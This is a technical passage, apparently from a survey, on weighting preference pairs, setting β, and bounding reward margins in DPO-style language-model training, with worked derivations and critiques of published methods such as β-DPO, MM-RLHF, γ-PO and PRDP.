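A weight can set a finite target if the same pair receives both labels. Suppose many judges compare responses A and B, and d is the reward difference in favour of A. A share σ(d) of the labels favours A, each with weight w(d), and a share σ(−d) favours B, each with weight w(−d). The average loss is

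−σ(d)w(d) log σ(βh) − σ(−d)w(−d) log σ(−βh)

Setting the derivative to zero, and using σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, gives the margin at the minimum:

βh = d + log[w(d)/w(−d)]

If the weight depends only on |d|, the last term is zero and the target stays at d. Below the threshold τ, MADPO's weights give a target of exactly c·d, as Rho intended. Above it, the cap fixes w(−d) at 1. With d = 8, τ = 7 and c = 0.5, the target becomes

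βh = 8 + log[σ(4)/σ(8)] = 7.98

instead of 4. Rho states the c·d target for every pair, but his proof covers only those below the threshold. His next proof deals with larger differences and includes the cap. Its condition for the minimum is σ(cd)σ(−βh) = σ(−d)σ(βh), which also gives 7.98. The proof correctly shows that a smaller c lowers the target, but since σ(cd) can't fall below 0.5, the reduction can never exceed log 2, or 0.69. The cap that keeps the gradients stable therefore removes almost all of the intended restraint on obvious pairs.

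Better parameters can't fix this. Lowering a pair's target by s requires giving the opposing label e^s times the weight of the usual label. Halving a target of 12 therefore requires a weight ratio of about 400 (e^6), which is the extreme weighting that the cap is meant to prevent.

RWPO's extra loss term avoids this problem by including both directions for every pair, so it doesn't depend on rare opposing labels. The better solution gets weight w and the worse one gets weight 1, which makes the target log w. With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.41 for a pair with an average reward difference and 1.8 for a pair with ten times the average.

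Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so these targets are a rough guide at best. They matter to the extent that similar pairs with opposite labels act like repeated judgements of one pair.

### Comparing the weight functions

The table shows the weight each function gives a pair, relative to a pair with d = 1. MADPO has the same settings as before.

| Weight function | d = −3 | d = 0.2 | d = 3 | d = 12 |
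|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, d | −3 | 0.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Square root, √d | undefined | 0.45 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Exponential, exp(d/2) | 0.14 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 245 |
| Capped, min(d, 3) | −3 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Saturating, 2σ(d) − 1 | −2.0 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| MADPO | 0.0001 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The saturating weight is the share of judges who would prefer the chosen response minus the share who would prefer the rejected one. As the reward difference grows, the weight rises quickly while larger differences still mean more reliable labels, then levels off, much like the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' difference model. In the batch of 64, the effective number of pairs is 60 with this weight, compared with 18 with linear weights. None of the experiments above tested the saturating weight, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

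Linear weights make sense when d measures a difference in a real quantity that the model should maximise, as in route planning. With scores from a reward model, a capped or saturating weight is safer, provided the scores are calibrated and negative weights are set to zero. Exponential weights have no good justification for preference pairs. MADPO may be worth trying, but it should be adopted only if it outperforms plain DPO trained without the disputed pairs.

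Whichever weight function is used, the weights should be divided by their mean so that they average 1. Otherwise, changing the function also changes the overall size of the loss, which matters even with Adam. If the mean weight is 5, gradient clipping will act more often, and any unweighted term in the loss, such as RRHF's imitation term, will count for a fifth as much relative to the weighted terms. Dividing by the mean doesn't make outliers any less dominant.

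The mean should be computed once over the whole dataset, after any cap is applied and before training starts. If one pair in 16 has d = 12 and the rest have d = 1, the mean linear weight is 1.69, and dividing by it gives each outlier a weight of 7.1. With a separate mean for each batch of 64, an outlier would get a weight of 10.2 in a batch where it is the only one and 5.4 in a batch with seven. The problem is worse when batches are split into small pieces to save memory and each piece is divided by its own mean. If every piece contains a single pair, every weight is 1 and the run is plain DPO.

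## Setting β for the dataset, the batch or the pair

Weighting pairs doesn't change β, but β also affects how strongly each pair influences the model. Many practitioners expect a higher β to keep the trained model closer to the reference model, because β originally set the penalty for moving away from it. Some methods also vary β with the reward difference, batch by batch or pair by pair. Whether a higher β actually keeps the model closer to the reference depends on how far training has progressed, because β affects the gradient in two ways.

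### What a higher β does to the gradient

In the coefficient βσ(−βh), the β in front scales the gradient, and the β inside the sigmoid sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as h grows. The table gives the coefficient for two common values of β.

| h | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.196 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 8.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0036 |

At the start of training, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gradient coefficient on every pair. The two coefficients become equal near a margin of h = 8.8, and by h = 20 the coefficient for β = 0.2 is less than a third of the one for β = 0.1. A higher β therefore weakens the update only on pairs that the model has already learned fairly well. If the gradient of h keeps the same size and no other pair interferes, gradient descent with β = 0.2 keeps the larger margin until both runs reach about h = 14. When h is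 negative, the higher β always gives the larger update, which does more harm if the label is wrong.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov measured the effect of the β in front of the gradient. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. At the first logged step, the average gradient divided by β was the same to within about 2% across this 20-fold range.

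Adam largely cancels this effect, as it does any constant factor in the gradient. Kruzhilov estimates that in two of his setups the cancellation broke down early in training only when β was around 0.00001 or lower, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. With Adam, runs with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 start at about the same speed and the run with the higher β slows down sooner, so the usual view of β is more accurate. But Adam can't correct the imbalance between pairs with different values of β. If β changes from one batch to the next, Adam's running estimate of the gradient's size also adapts too slowly to cancel the change.

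### The β that moves the model furthest

With SGD, the two effects together determine how far a whole run moves the model. Kruzhilov trained for six epochs with many values of β and the same learning rate. These are some of his results, taken from the checkpoint with the best validation score in each run:

| β | KL from the reference model, per token | Average h on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
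| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |

Up to about 0.0025, a higher β moved the model further from the reference model. Beyond about 0.003, it moved the model less far.

He explains this with a stopping tolerance τ. Once a pair's coefficient falls below τ, its updates no longer matter, because of noise in the gradient, the falling learning rate or the limited length of the run. Setting βσ(−βh) equal to τ gives the margin at which a pair stalls:

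h = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

The coefficient starts at β/2, so if β is no more than 2τ, the pair stalls before it moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stalling margin rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then declines. The peak in his data implies that τ is about 0.0006, so the dead zone should end at about β = 0.0012.

The formula reproduces the shape of the measured curve once he scales its margins down to about a third. He acknowledges that this agreement is not an independent test, because he estimated τ from the same runs. Training still changes the model inside the dead zone. At β = 0.001, which is in that zone, the model moved further from the reference model than at β = 0.02.

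The peak's location will not carry over to another run, because τ depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model, halving the learning rate doubles τ, which doubles the β at the peak. In his experiment, the usual values of β all lie beyond the peak, where a higher β does keep the model closer to the reference model. A much lower learning rate or a shorter run could put the peak inside the usual range. Anyone comparing values of β with SGD should therefore tune the learning rate for each value.

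### Equal losses from different models

The DPO loss depends only on the product βh, so it is a poor guide to how far a model has moved. If every pair had the same margin, a loss of 0.52 would mean βh = 0.38. In that case, h would be 38 with β = 0.01 and 19 with β = 0.02.

Kruzhilov's two runs on UltraFeedback show that validation loss can be a poor guide to choosing β. One run used β = 0.01, and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate, so that their first steps were the same size. From the end of the first epoch, their validation losses never differed by more than 0.005. After six epochs, however, the first model's KL from the reference model was 0.81 per token and the second's was 0.28, and their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

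Matching the first steps does not always make the losses coincide. On HH-RLHF with another model, the validation losses still differed by up to 0.03. Even so, whenever β varies between runs, a fair comparison needs a measure that does not include the run's own β, such as the average h, the KL, or a validation loss computed with the same β for every run.

Kruzhilov also proposes a loss that separates the two roles of β, called the centred softplus:

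loss = (1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βh))/2]

This is the DPO loss minus log 2, all divided by β. With a single β for the whole dataset, the subtraction and division don't change which model minimises the loss. The coefficient becomes σ(−βh), which is 0.5 at the start for every β. At h = 20, it is 0.12 for β = 0.1 and 0.018 for β = 0.2. β now controls only where the loss saturates, and a higher β gives a smaller coefficient at every positive margin.

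Multiplying the learning rate by β lets this loss reproduce a standard SGD run, so a learning rate of 0.001 with β = 0.01 becomes 0.00001. As β approaches 0, the loss approaches −h/2, which never saturates, and this limiting case was less stable than any of his runs with a positive β. He presents the new loss as easier to tune and monitor rather than as a way to train better models. With matched learning rates, eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference on two benchmarks.

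Separating the two effects of β matters more when β varies between pairs. In plain DPO, raising one pair's β from 0.1 to 0.2 also doubles its initial weight relative to the other pairs. Dividing each pair's loss by its own β removes that extra weight, so experiments with the centred softplus can show which effect makes a per-pair method work or fail.

### The case for changing β during training

The best-known method for adapting β comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*. They first trained open Pythia models on two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version was the original dataset, in which the rejected response is often nearly as good as the chosen one. The "high gap" version kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with text from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the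 test data.

On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%, but a higher β improved the win rate on the high-gap data. Wu and colleagues conclude that β should be low for close pairs, which are informative, and high for obvious pairs, to prevent overfitting.

The experiment shows that the best β depends on the data, but the size of the gap may not be the reason. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the rejected responses. In the high-gap version, the rejected text comes from a model probably much like the one being trained, so the trained model may learn to avoid its own style. Another result in the paper makes it hard to treat a small gap as a sign of quality. Of the several filters tested, the best removed the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients. According to the paper, these pairs have the smallest differences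 and are especially prone to flipped labels.

Their simplest rule gives each pair its own β:

β_i = β₀[1 + α(M_i − M₀)]

M_i is the pair's implicit reward margin β₀h_i, M₀ is a typical margin, and α sets how strongly β responds to the difference between them. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a pair whose margin is 1 above M₀ gets β = 0.16. The recommended version replaces M_i with its average over the batch, so all the pairs in a batch share one β. It handles each batch of 64 pairs as follows.

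1. Compute M_i for every pair.
2. Update M₀ and the standard deviation s with moving averages, keeping 90% of the old value and taking 10% from the new batch.
3. Draw 80% of the pairs at random, favouring those near M₀. A pair's chance of being drawn depends on the Gaussian weight exp(−(M_i − M₀)²/2s²).
4. Average M_i over the selected pairs and compute β from the average. (The published algorithm cites the per-pair formula at this step, apparently by mistake.)
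5. Update the model on the selected pairs, using the DPO loss with this β.

If the margins are normally distributed, the filter keeps about 94% of pairs at the average margin, 30% of those two standard deviations away and 3% of those three away. It filters both tails equally, on the reasoning that the model learns little from pairs with very high margins and that pairs with very low margins may be mislabelled.

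Because M₀ follows the average margin, β rises only when a batch has higher margins than recent batches. On a dataset containing only high-gap pairs, M₀ would rise along with the margins and β would stay near β₀, even though the first experiment suggests that such a dataset needs a higher β. The method therefore still requires tuning β₀.

Averaging also keeps changes in β small. The average of 64 independent margins has one eighth the standard deviation of a single margin. If individual margins have a standard deviation of 1 and α is 0.6, β typically varies around β₀ by 60% when set per pair and by 7.5% when set per batch of 64.

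Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on HH-RLHF, with these win rates:

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Per-batch β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filter only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

The filter accounts for most of the gain on the small model, and the changing β does more for the large one. A gain of 3.7 points is surprisingly large if β moves by only a few per cent, and the results have no error bars. In Rho's later comparison, β-DPO came much closer to MADPO than plain DPO did. This supports the complete method but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

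### Why per-pair β did worse

Wu and colleagues compared the per-pair and per-batch rules by mixing the two datasets in different proportions. The table gives the win rates for the smallest and largest shares of high-gap pairs.

| Method | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 50.17% | 29.15% |
| Per-pair β | 49.18% | 16.82% |
| Per-batch β | 57.68% | 34.92% |

The drop of 12 points with per-pair β at 40% high-gap pairs is too large to dismiss. The gain of 6 points with per-batch β is harder to interpret. Both adaptive versions seem to include the filter, which plain DPO lacks. Plain DPO also seems to have used β = 0.1, although the paper's first experiment favours a higher value for high-gap data, so a better-tuned fixed β might have done as well. Something else may also have gone wrong at 40%, because the win rate with fixed β was still 47.95% at 30%.

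Wu and colleagues argue that per-pair β magnifies outliers because extreme margins produce extreme values of β, which make the model update much faster on some pairs than on others and push the margins further apart. As evidence, they show that margins are more spread out after training with per-pair β than with per-batch β.

The formula suggests a more specific mechanism. The table below uses β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6 and M₀ = 0, with β_i treated as a constant within each step.

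| h | Per-pair β | Coefficient with fixed β | Coefficient with per-pair β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.02 | 0.088 | −0.008 |
| −10 | 0.04 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

With fixed β, pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the strongest push towards the right order. The per-pair rule removes most of that push and, at h = −20, reverses it. h can then fall further for these pairs, which would widen the lower end of the distribution. At the upper end, the rule pushes less than fixed β does by h = 20, so it's not clear that overly strong updates on easy pairs are the cause.

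The reversal happens because a linear rule has no lower limit. β_i becomes negative whenever

M_i < M₀ − 1/α

With α = 0.6, this means a margin more than 1.67 below M₀, or an h more than 16.7 below average. If the margins are normally distributed, about 5% of pairs are that low with a standard deviation of 1, and about 20% with a standard deviation of 2. The average of a batch would almost never be that low by chance, so Rho's warning that β can turn negative matters much more for the per-pair rule.

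If the code also differentiates through β_i, the reversal is stronger and begins at h = −8.3 instead of −16.7. At h = −20, the coefficient is then −0.056. The published algorithm does not specify whether the code does this.

The code may also limit β in a way the formulas don't show. In one test, Wu and colleagues held M₀ constant instead of updating it, and M₀ = 10 gave a win rate of nearly 57%. With α = 0.6, the batch formula would start that run at β = −0.5, which would train the model to prefer the rejected responses. The win rate is plausible only if α was much smaller or the code stopped β from going negative. When reusing the method, it is worth checking the code for such a limit and logging the lowest β in the run.

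### A bounded β for each pair

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, kept β separate for each pair but changed both the signal and the rule. They work with models that take images and video as well as text. Their annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and they train on every pair of responses with different ranks, so obvious and subtle preferences end up in the same dataset. They compute β from a separate reward model's difference d:

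β(d) = β₀[1 + w(1 − e^(−kd))]

Here w sets the maximum increase in β (it is not a pair weight), and k sets how quickly β approaches that maximum. For positive d, β stays between β₀ and (1 + w)β₀. For illustration, with β₀ = 0.1, w = 0.5 and k = 0.5, β is 0.120 at d = 1, 0.139 at d = 3 and 0.150 at d = 12. In the earlier batch of 64 with four outliers, the outliers' share of the initial gradient scale would be about 8%, compared with 44% when each pair is weighted by d.

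The formula can make β negative when the reward difference is negative. At d = −3, the same settings give β = −0.07. Zhang and colleagues say they keep β between β₀ and (1 + w)β₀, so an implementation also needs to enforce the lower limit explicitly. A pair on which the reward model disagrees with the human label then gets β₀, the same as a pair with no reward difference.

How often this happens depends on the reward model. The paper's reward model writes a critique of each response before scoring it, and it agreed with the human ranking on 85% of 170 held-out pairs, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Agreement was 100% for long answers but only 66% for safety questions. Each category had few examples, but the difference may be a reason to check d separately for each kind of prompt before using it to set β.

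Zhang and colleagues raise β for clear preferences to give those pairs a stronger influence, while Wu and colleagues raise it for the same pairs to make updates more cautious. Both effects can occur, at different stages of training. With β₀ = 0.1 and w = 0.5, a pair at the upper limit has a larger coefficient than a pair at β₀ until h reaches about 10, and a smaller one afterwards. The rule therefore mostly gives clear pairs slightly more weight in a short run that ends with small margins, and mostly makes them saturate earlier in a long run.

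Training reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour in LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 40.2% to 13.9%, and raised its win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation about images, from 15.2% to 37.2%. These figures compare the model before and after the entire procedure, which includes a new dataset of 120,000 pairs and often an extra loss for imitating good responses, so they don't show how much the changing β contributed. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the reward signal increased the gains, and they ran their ablations on a fifth of the data.

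They also set β₀ to 0.1 and argue that the dynamic rule makes manual tuning unnecessary. That claim seems too strong, because the rule can't set β below 0.1 or above its upper limit. It couldn't use β = 0.01, for example, even if a dataset needed it.

### Separating the possible causes

Three features of the per-pair rule in β-DPO could each explain its failure. The rule gives pairs in the same batch different values of β, puts no limits on those values, and calculates them from the model's own margin, which can create the feedback loop described earlier. The bounded rule in *MM-RLHF* shares only the first feature. Its good results suggest that per-pair β can be harmless, but the two methods were also tested with different models, data and reward signals.

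Another experiment by Wu and colleagues helps narrow this down. They replaced the model's own margin with reward differences from two external reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses a fixed target margin and no reference model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Fixed β | Per-pair β | Per-batch β |
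|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 44.70% | 43.84% | 45.65% |
| ArmoRM | 53.70% | 49.05% | 54.86% |

Per-pair β did worse again, by 4.7 points with ArmoRM and 0.9 points with PairRM, though the smaller drop could be chance. External scores don't change as the model trains, so the feedback loop can't have caused these losses. The lack of limits on β or per-pair β itself could have, but Wu and colleagues do not report how far β moved in these runs or whether it became negative. Changing β in SimPO also changes the average log-probability gap that a pair must reach, which is another possible cause.

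The lack of limits looks like the best explanation at present, because it accounts for the reversed gradients, for the better results with batch averages and for the absence of an obvious failure in *MM-RLHF*. A direct test would repeat the mixture with 40% high-gap pairs and train with per-pair β in four ways:

| Signal | Linear rule | Bounded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own margin | Repeats the original failure | Shows whether limits are enough |
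| External reward difference | Shows whether the failure needs feedback | Tests the *MM-RLHF* approach on the same data |

All four runs need the same filter, the same average β and several random seeds. The code should treat β as a constant when it computes gradients. If both bounded runs match or beat a well-tuned fixed β while both linear runs fail, the cause is the lack of bounds. If only the runs that use the model's own margin fail, the cause is feedback. If all four do worse than fixed β, the problem is probably per-pair β itself.

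Three more runs would make the answer clearer. The first would shuffle the β values among the pairs, which keeps their spread but removes any connection with the reward difference. If the shuffled run does equally well, the reward difference adds nothing useful. The second would use the per-pair rule with α divided by 8, so that β varies about as much as it does with batch averages. The third would divide each pair's loss by its own β, as in the centred softplus, to separate the effect of changing a pair's weight from that of changing where its loss saturates.

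## Bounding or normalising the reward difference

Changing β changes where a pair's loss saturates, but not the reward difference given by the reward model. Another group of methods limits that difference or the loss's target margin. They give each pair a finite target, rescale margins by response length or by prompt, or rescale the scores before a reinforcement learning update. Nearly all of them bound some quantity, but often that quantity is not the gradient.

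### One target for every pair

IPO uses a squared error to ask every pair for the same margin:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, that margin is h = 5. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again when h exceeds the target. Pairs with d = 12 and d = 1 start with the same coefficient on the gradient of h.

That coefficient is 2(5 − h), which has no upper limit. It is 10 at the start and 50 for a pair whose h has fallen to −20. In plain DPO, the same fall would less than double the coefficient. IPO also pushes h back down for pairs that have passed the target. At h = 20 the coefficient is −30, three times its starting size and in the opposite direction, even though the model ranks the pair correctly.

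Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, compared IPO with DPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. IPO's average score on two chat benchmarks was lower than DPO's for three of the models (35.2 against 40.7 for Llama 3 8B, for instance) and equal for the fourth.

### Matching the reward difference

Regression methods keep the squared error but use the reward difference as the target:

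loss = (βh − d)²

The coefficient on the gradient of h is now 2β(d − βh), so it grows in proportion to the error, d − βh. At the start of training, h is 0 and the coefficient is 2βd. With β = 0.1, that is 0.2 for a pair with d = 1 and 2.4, or 12 times as much, for a pair with d = 12. In the earlier batch of 64, the four outliers therefore have 44% of the gradient scale, the same share as when d multiplies the DPO loss.

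Later in training, the outliers' influence fades under the weighted logistic loss as the model learns them. Under the squared error, if the pairs don't interfere and their gradients of h are equally long, each step closes the same fraction of every pair's remaining gap, so the outliers keep their 44% share for the whole run.

In one respect the squared error is gentler. Its curvature with respect to h is 2β² for every pair, whatever the value of d, so an outlier doesn't directly lower the stable learning rate as a large weight does. (It can still do so indirectly, because the remaining error multiplies the curvature of h as a function of the parameters.)

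The main argument for regression is that it gives the reward difference a finite target. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) examine what can happen without one. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. Under these assumptions, some of the models that minimise the DPO loss put nearly all probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data, and almost none on the chosen ones. Raising β may slow the approach to such a model but doesn't rule it out.

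In a toy model, a response's probability depends only on how often it uses each word. If the chosen and rejected responses differ in more than one word, every DPO step lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. Training shifts probability towards text that repeats the word that best distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

Fisch and colleagues instead propose reward distillation, which trains the language model to reproduce a reward model's differences by minimising the squared error above. They prove that, with sufficiently varied responses, this has the same solution as the RLHF objective. The method can use any two scored responses to a prompt, so it needs no preference labels, and the responses are scored only once, before training. In a more cautious version, they maximise the worst-case improvement over a family of plausible reward models, which is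 equivalent to adding a KL penalty. They report results similar to those of earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better results than DPO and IPO on biased data.

A finite target can still be too large. With β = 0.1, matching d = 12 requires h = 120. If the true difference is 2, the model should stop at h = 20 but keeps moving well past it. Temperature scaling corrects the target if it is too large because the whole score scale is too large. Replacing d with min(d, 3) limits every target to at most h = 30.

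### Soft labels, fixed and changing

Reward-aware preference optimisation is a family of losses that also match βh to d but allow other measures of the mismatch. A useful one is the cross-entropy between the two predicted probabilities:

loss = −σ(d) log σ(βh) − σ(−d) log σ(−βh)

Like the squared error, this loss is lowest at βh = d, but its coefficient, β[σ(d) − σ(βh)], never exceeds β. At the first step, the coefficient equals the DPO coefficient multiplied by 2σ(d) − 1, the saturating weight from the comparison of weight functions. Negative differences need no special rule, because the target is then negative too.

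The table shows the pull of a pair with d = 12 as the model learns it, relative to the pull of a pair with d = 1 at the start of training under the same loss.

| βh of the outlier | Squared error | DPO loss weighted by d | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 11 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the exact value of a large d hardly matters. Pairs with d = 6 and d = 12 behave almost identically, which is sensible if the reward model can't reliably tell a difference of 6 from one of 12.

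POWER-DL also updates the preference labels during training, so that the gradient shrinks on pairs that look untrustworthy. In simplified form, the gradient coefficient is β[l − σ(βh)], where l is the label. Plain DPO keeps l at 1. Suppose training on other pairs has moved a doubtful pair to βh = −2, where σ(βh) is 0.12. The coefficient is 0.88β with l = 1 and 0.18β with l = 0.3, and it vanishes once l reaches 0.12. A correctly labelled pair that is hard to learn can lose its gradient in the same way, so the labels should change slowly enough for the model to learn such pairs first.

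### Limiting the step instead of the target

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *PRDP* that regression on reward differences was unstable when fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model creates an image by removing noise in 50 steps, and the log-probabilities of these steps replace the token log-probabilities used for text. The loss is (h − d/β)², the squared error above divided by β². When trained directly on this loss, the model soon produced meaningless noise.

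Their remedy is proximal updates, an idea from PPO. Each round goes as follows.

1. Save a snapshot of the model, generate several images per prompt with it, and score them.
2. Compute the squared error for each pair of images with the same prompt.
3. Compute it again after clipping each image's log-ratio to a small interval around its value under the snapshot.
4. Use whichever of the two errors is larger for the update.

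If an image's log-ratio has moved past the edge of the interval in the direction that reduces the error, the clipped error is larger. It is flat there, so the image's gradient is zero until the next snapshot. If the log-ratio has moved the wrong way, the unclipped error is larger and its gradient moves the log-ratio back. A pair with d = 12 still starts with a gradient 12 times as large as an ordinary pair's, but the gradient becomes zero once the pair has moved the permitted distance, which is the same for both.

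Deng and colleagues compared the method with DDPO, a policy-gradient method that also clips its updates. They trained on either 45 prompts or more than 100,000.

| Method | 45 prompts | More than 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO without clipping | Unstable | Unstable |
| DDPO with clipping | Stable | Unstable |
| PRDP without clipping | Unstable | Unstable |
| PRDP with clipping | Stable | Stable |

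After the large runs, the average score on one set of unseen prompts was 0.305 for PRDP and 0.250 for DDPO, compared with 0.267 for the original model. Both methods were trained to maximise this score, so the figures are better evidence of stability than of image quality.

The large-scale result is hard to explain from the published settings, which list a single gradient update per snapshot. At the first update, the model is still identical to the snapshot, so clipping has no effect. The evidence for clipping comes mainly from the small-scale runs, which made ten updates per snapshot.

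The model also probably did not come close to matching the reward differences. The small-scale runs used β = 0.00003, so a score difference of 0.03 sets a target of 1,000, while the clipping interval was about a millionth for each denoising step. When the target is that far away, the coefficient stays almost exactly proportional to d. PRDP then behaves much like a policy-gradient method that weights pairs by their reward difference and limits each step. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for limiting the steps than for using d as a target.

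### How response length changes the margin

Longer responses also reach a given target for h with a smaller change per token, because h sums the changes over all tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.01 and lowers it by 0.01 for each token in the rejected response. Then h is 2 if both responses have 100 tokens, and 20 if both have 1,000. With β = 0.1, the DPO coefficient is 0.045 for the short pair and 0.012 for the long one. The long pair already looks mostly learned, although the model has changed by the same amount per token on both.

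Length normalisation divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before subtracting. This can reverse the sign of the margin when the responses differ in length. If a 400-token chosen response has an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token and a 100-token rejected response has an average of 0.02, the ordinary margin is 4 − 2 = 2, but the normalised margin is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01.

SimPO depends on length normalisation because it has no reference model. If two responses both average a log-probability of −1 per token, a 400-token response totals −400 and a 100-token response totals −100. The gap of 300 comes entirely from length. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes most of this gap.

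Length normalisation gives each token in a 20-token refusal 50 times the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer. The normalised margin also no longer equals the reward difference at the RLHF optimum, so that part of DPO's derivation no longer applies. Keeping the same scale for responses of average length requires multiplying β by that length, so β = 0.1 becomes 50 if responses average 500 tokens.

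### Target margins that adapt to each pair

SimPO subtracts a fixed target margin γ inside the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(m − γ)

where m is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. This is a soft target, since the loss keeps falling beyond it, and the coefficient on the gradient of m stays below 1.

A badly chosen γ can still ruin a run. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the low-gap and high-gap data from the β-DPO experiments. On the low-gap data, the win rate was 49% with γ = 1, 47% with γ = 3 and 3% with γ = 6. On the high-gap data, it stayed between 30% and 31% for all three values. They attribute this contrast to the size of the gaps, but the different values of β they used could explain much of it. With β = 2 on the low-gap data, reaching γ = 6 takes a difference of 3 in average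 log-probability (a factor of about 20 in probability per token). With β = 10 on the high-gap data, it takes a difference of only 0.6.

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target γ_i. It chooses the targets by minimising

average of −log σ(m_i − γ_i) + τ × KL(p ‖ uniform)

where p_i is the pair's share of the sum of all the targets, and τ sets how strongly the KL term keeps those shares equal. The average target stays at a chosen value γ₀, so raising one pair's target means lowering another's. A pair with a large margin can take a higher target at little cost in loss, while a pair with a small or negative margin gets a lower one. The reasoning is that small margins often come from ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, which should have less influence.

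A small batch doesn't reliably show which margins are typical, and its composition varies from step to step. γ-PO therefore keeps a queue of recent margins in which the newest replace the oldest. It computes targets for 256 margins at a time, using 20 iterations of a simple solver, and then applies only those for the current batch. This added less than 1% to training time.

The formula keeps the targets close together. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the largest target can be at most exp(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. With the published settings for Llama 3, γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, this factor is 1.04. For a pair with a margin of zero, lowering the target by 4% reduces the gradient by less than 1%. (Some SimPO code specifies γ as a fraction of β. If these settings do too, the factor is 1.5.) Such a narrow range makes extreme updates unlikely, but it also makes it hard to see how the targets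 could change the trained model much.

Yet adding γ-PO to SimPO reportedly produced sizeable gains in the average benchmark score: from 44.1 to 47.1 on Llama 3, from 26.9 to 29.0 on Mistral, from 63.6 to 66.6 on Gemma 2 and from 40.2 to 46.0 on Qwen 2.5. Sun and colleagues then tested resistance to noise by randomly flipping labels in the Mistral data.

| Share of labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
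|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 |

γ-PO is ahead in every row, but flipping labels cost it slightly more than it cost SimPO, so the test doesn't show that adaptive targets protect against noise. Their theoretical argument, that a lower target acts like a softer label, has a similar weakness. For a pair that the model ranks correctly, softening the label raises the loss, whereas lowering the target reduces it.

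In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) later ran γ-PO on top of DPO with different data. On two sets of prompts, it won 47% and 55% of comparisons against plain DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model, and 54% and 50% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Only the 55% is clearly above an even split. They didn't test the SimPO version, which had some of the largest gains in the original results.

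### A margin that can't exceed 1

ξ-DPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, bounds the margin itself. Write a for a response's average log-probability per token. The ratio margin is

m = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / |a_chosen + a_rejected|

Log-probabilities are never positive, so the difference between two of them can't be larger than the size of their sum, and m always lies between −1 and 1. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, for example, m is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Multiplying both by β would leave m unchanged, which removes β from the method. The loss is

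loss = LeakyReLU(ξ − m)²

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size. Pairs below the target ξ therefore get an ordinary squared error, and pairs above it get almost no gradient.

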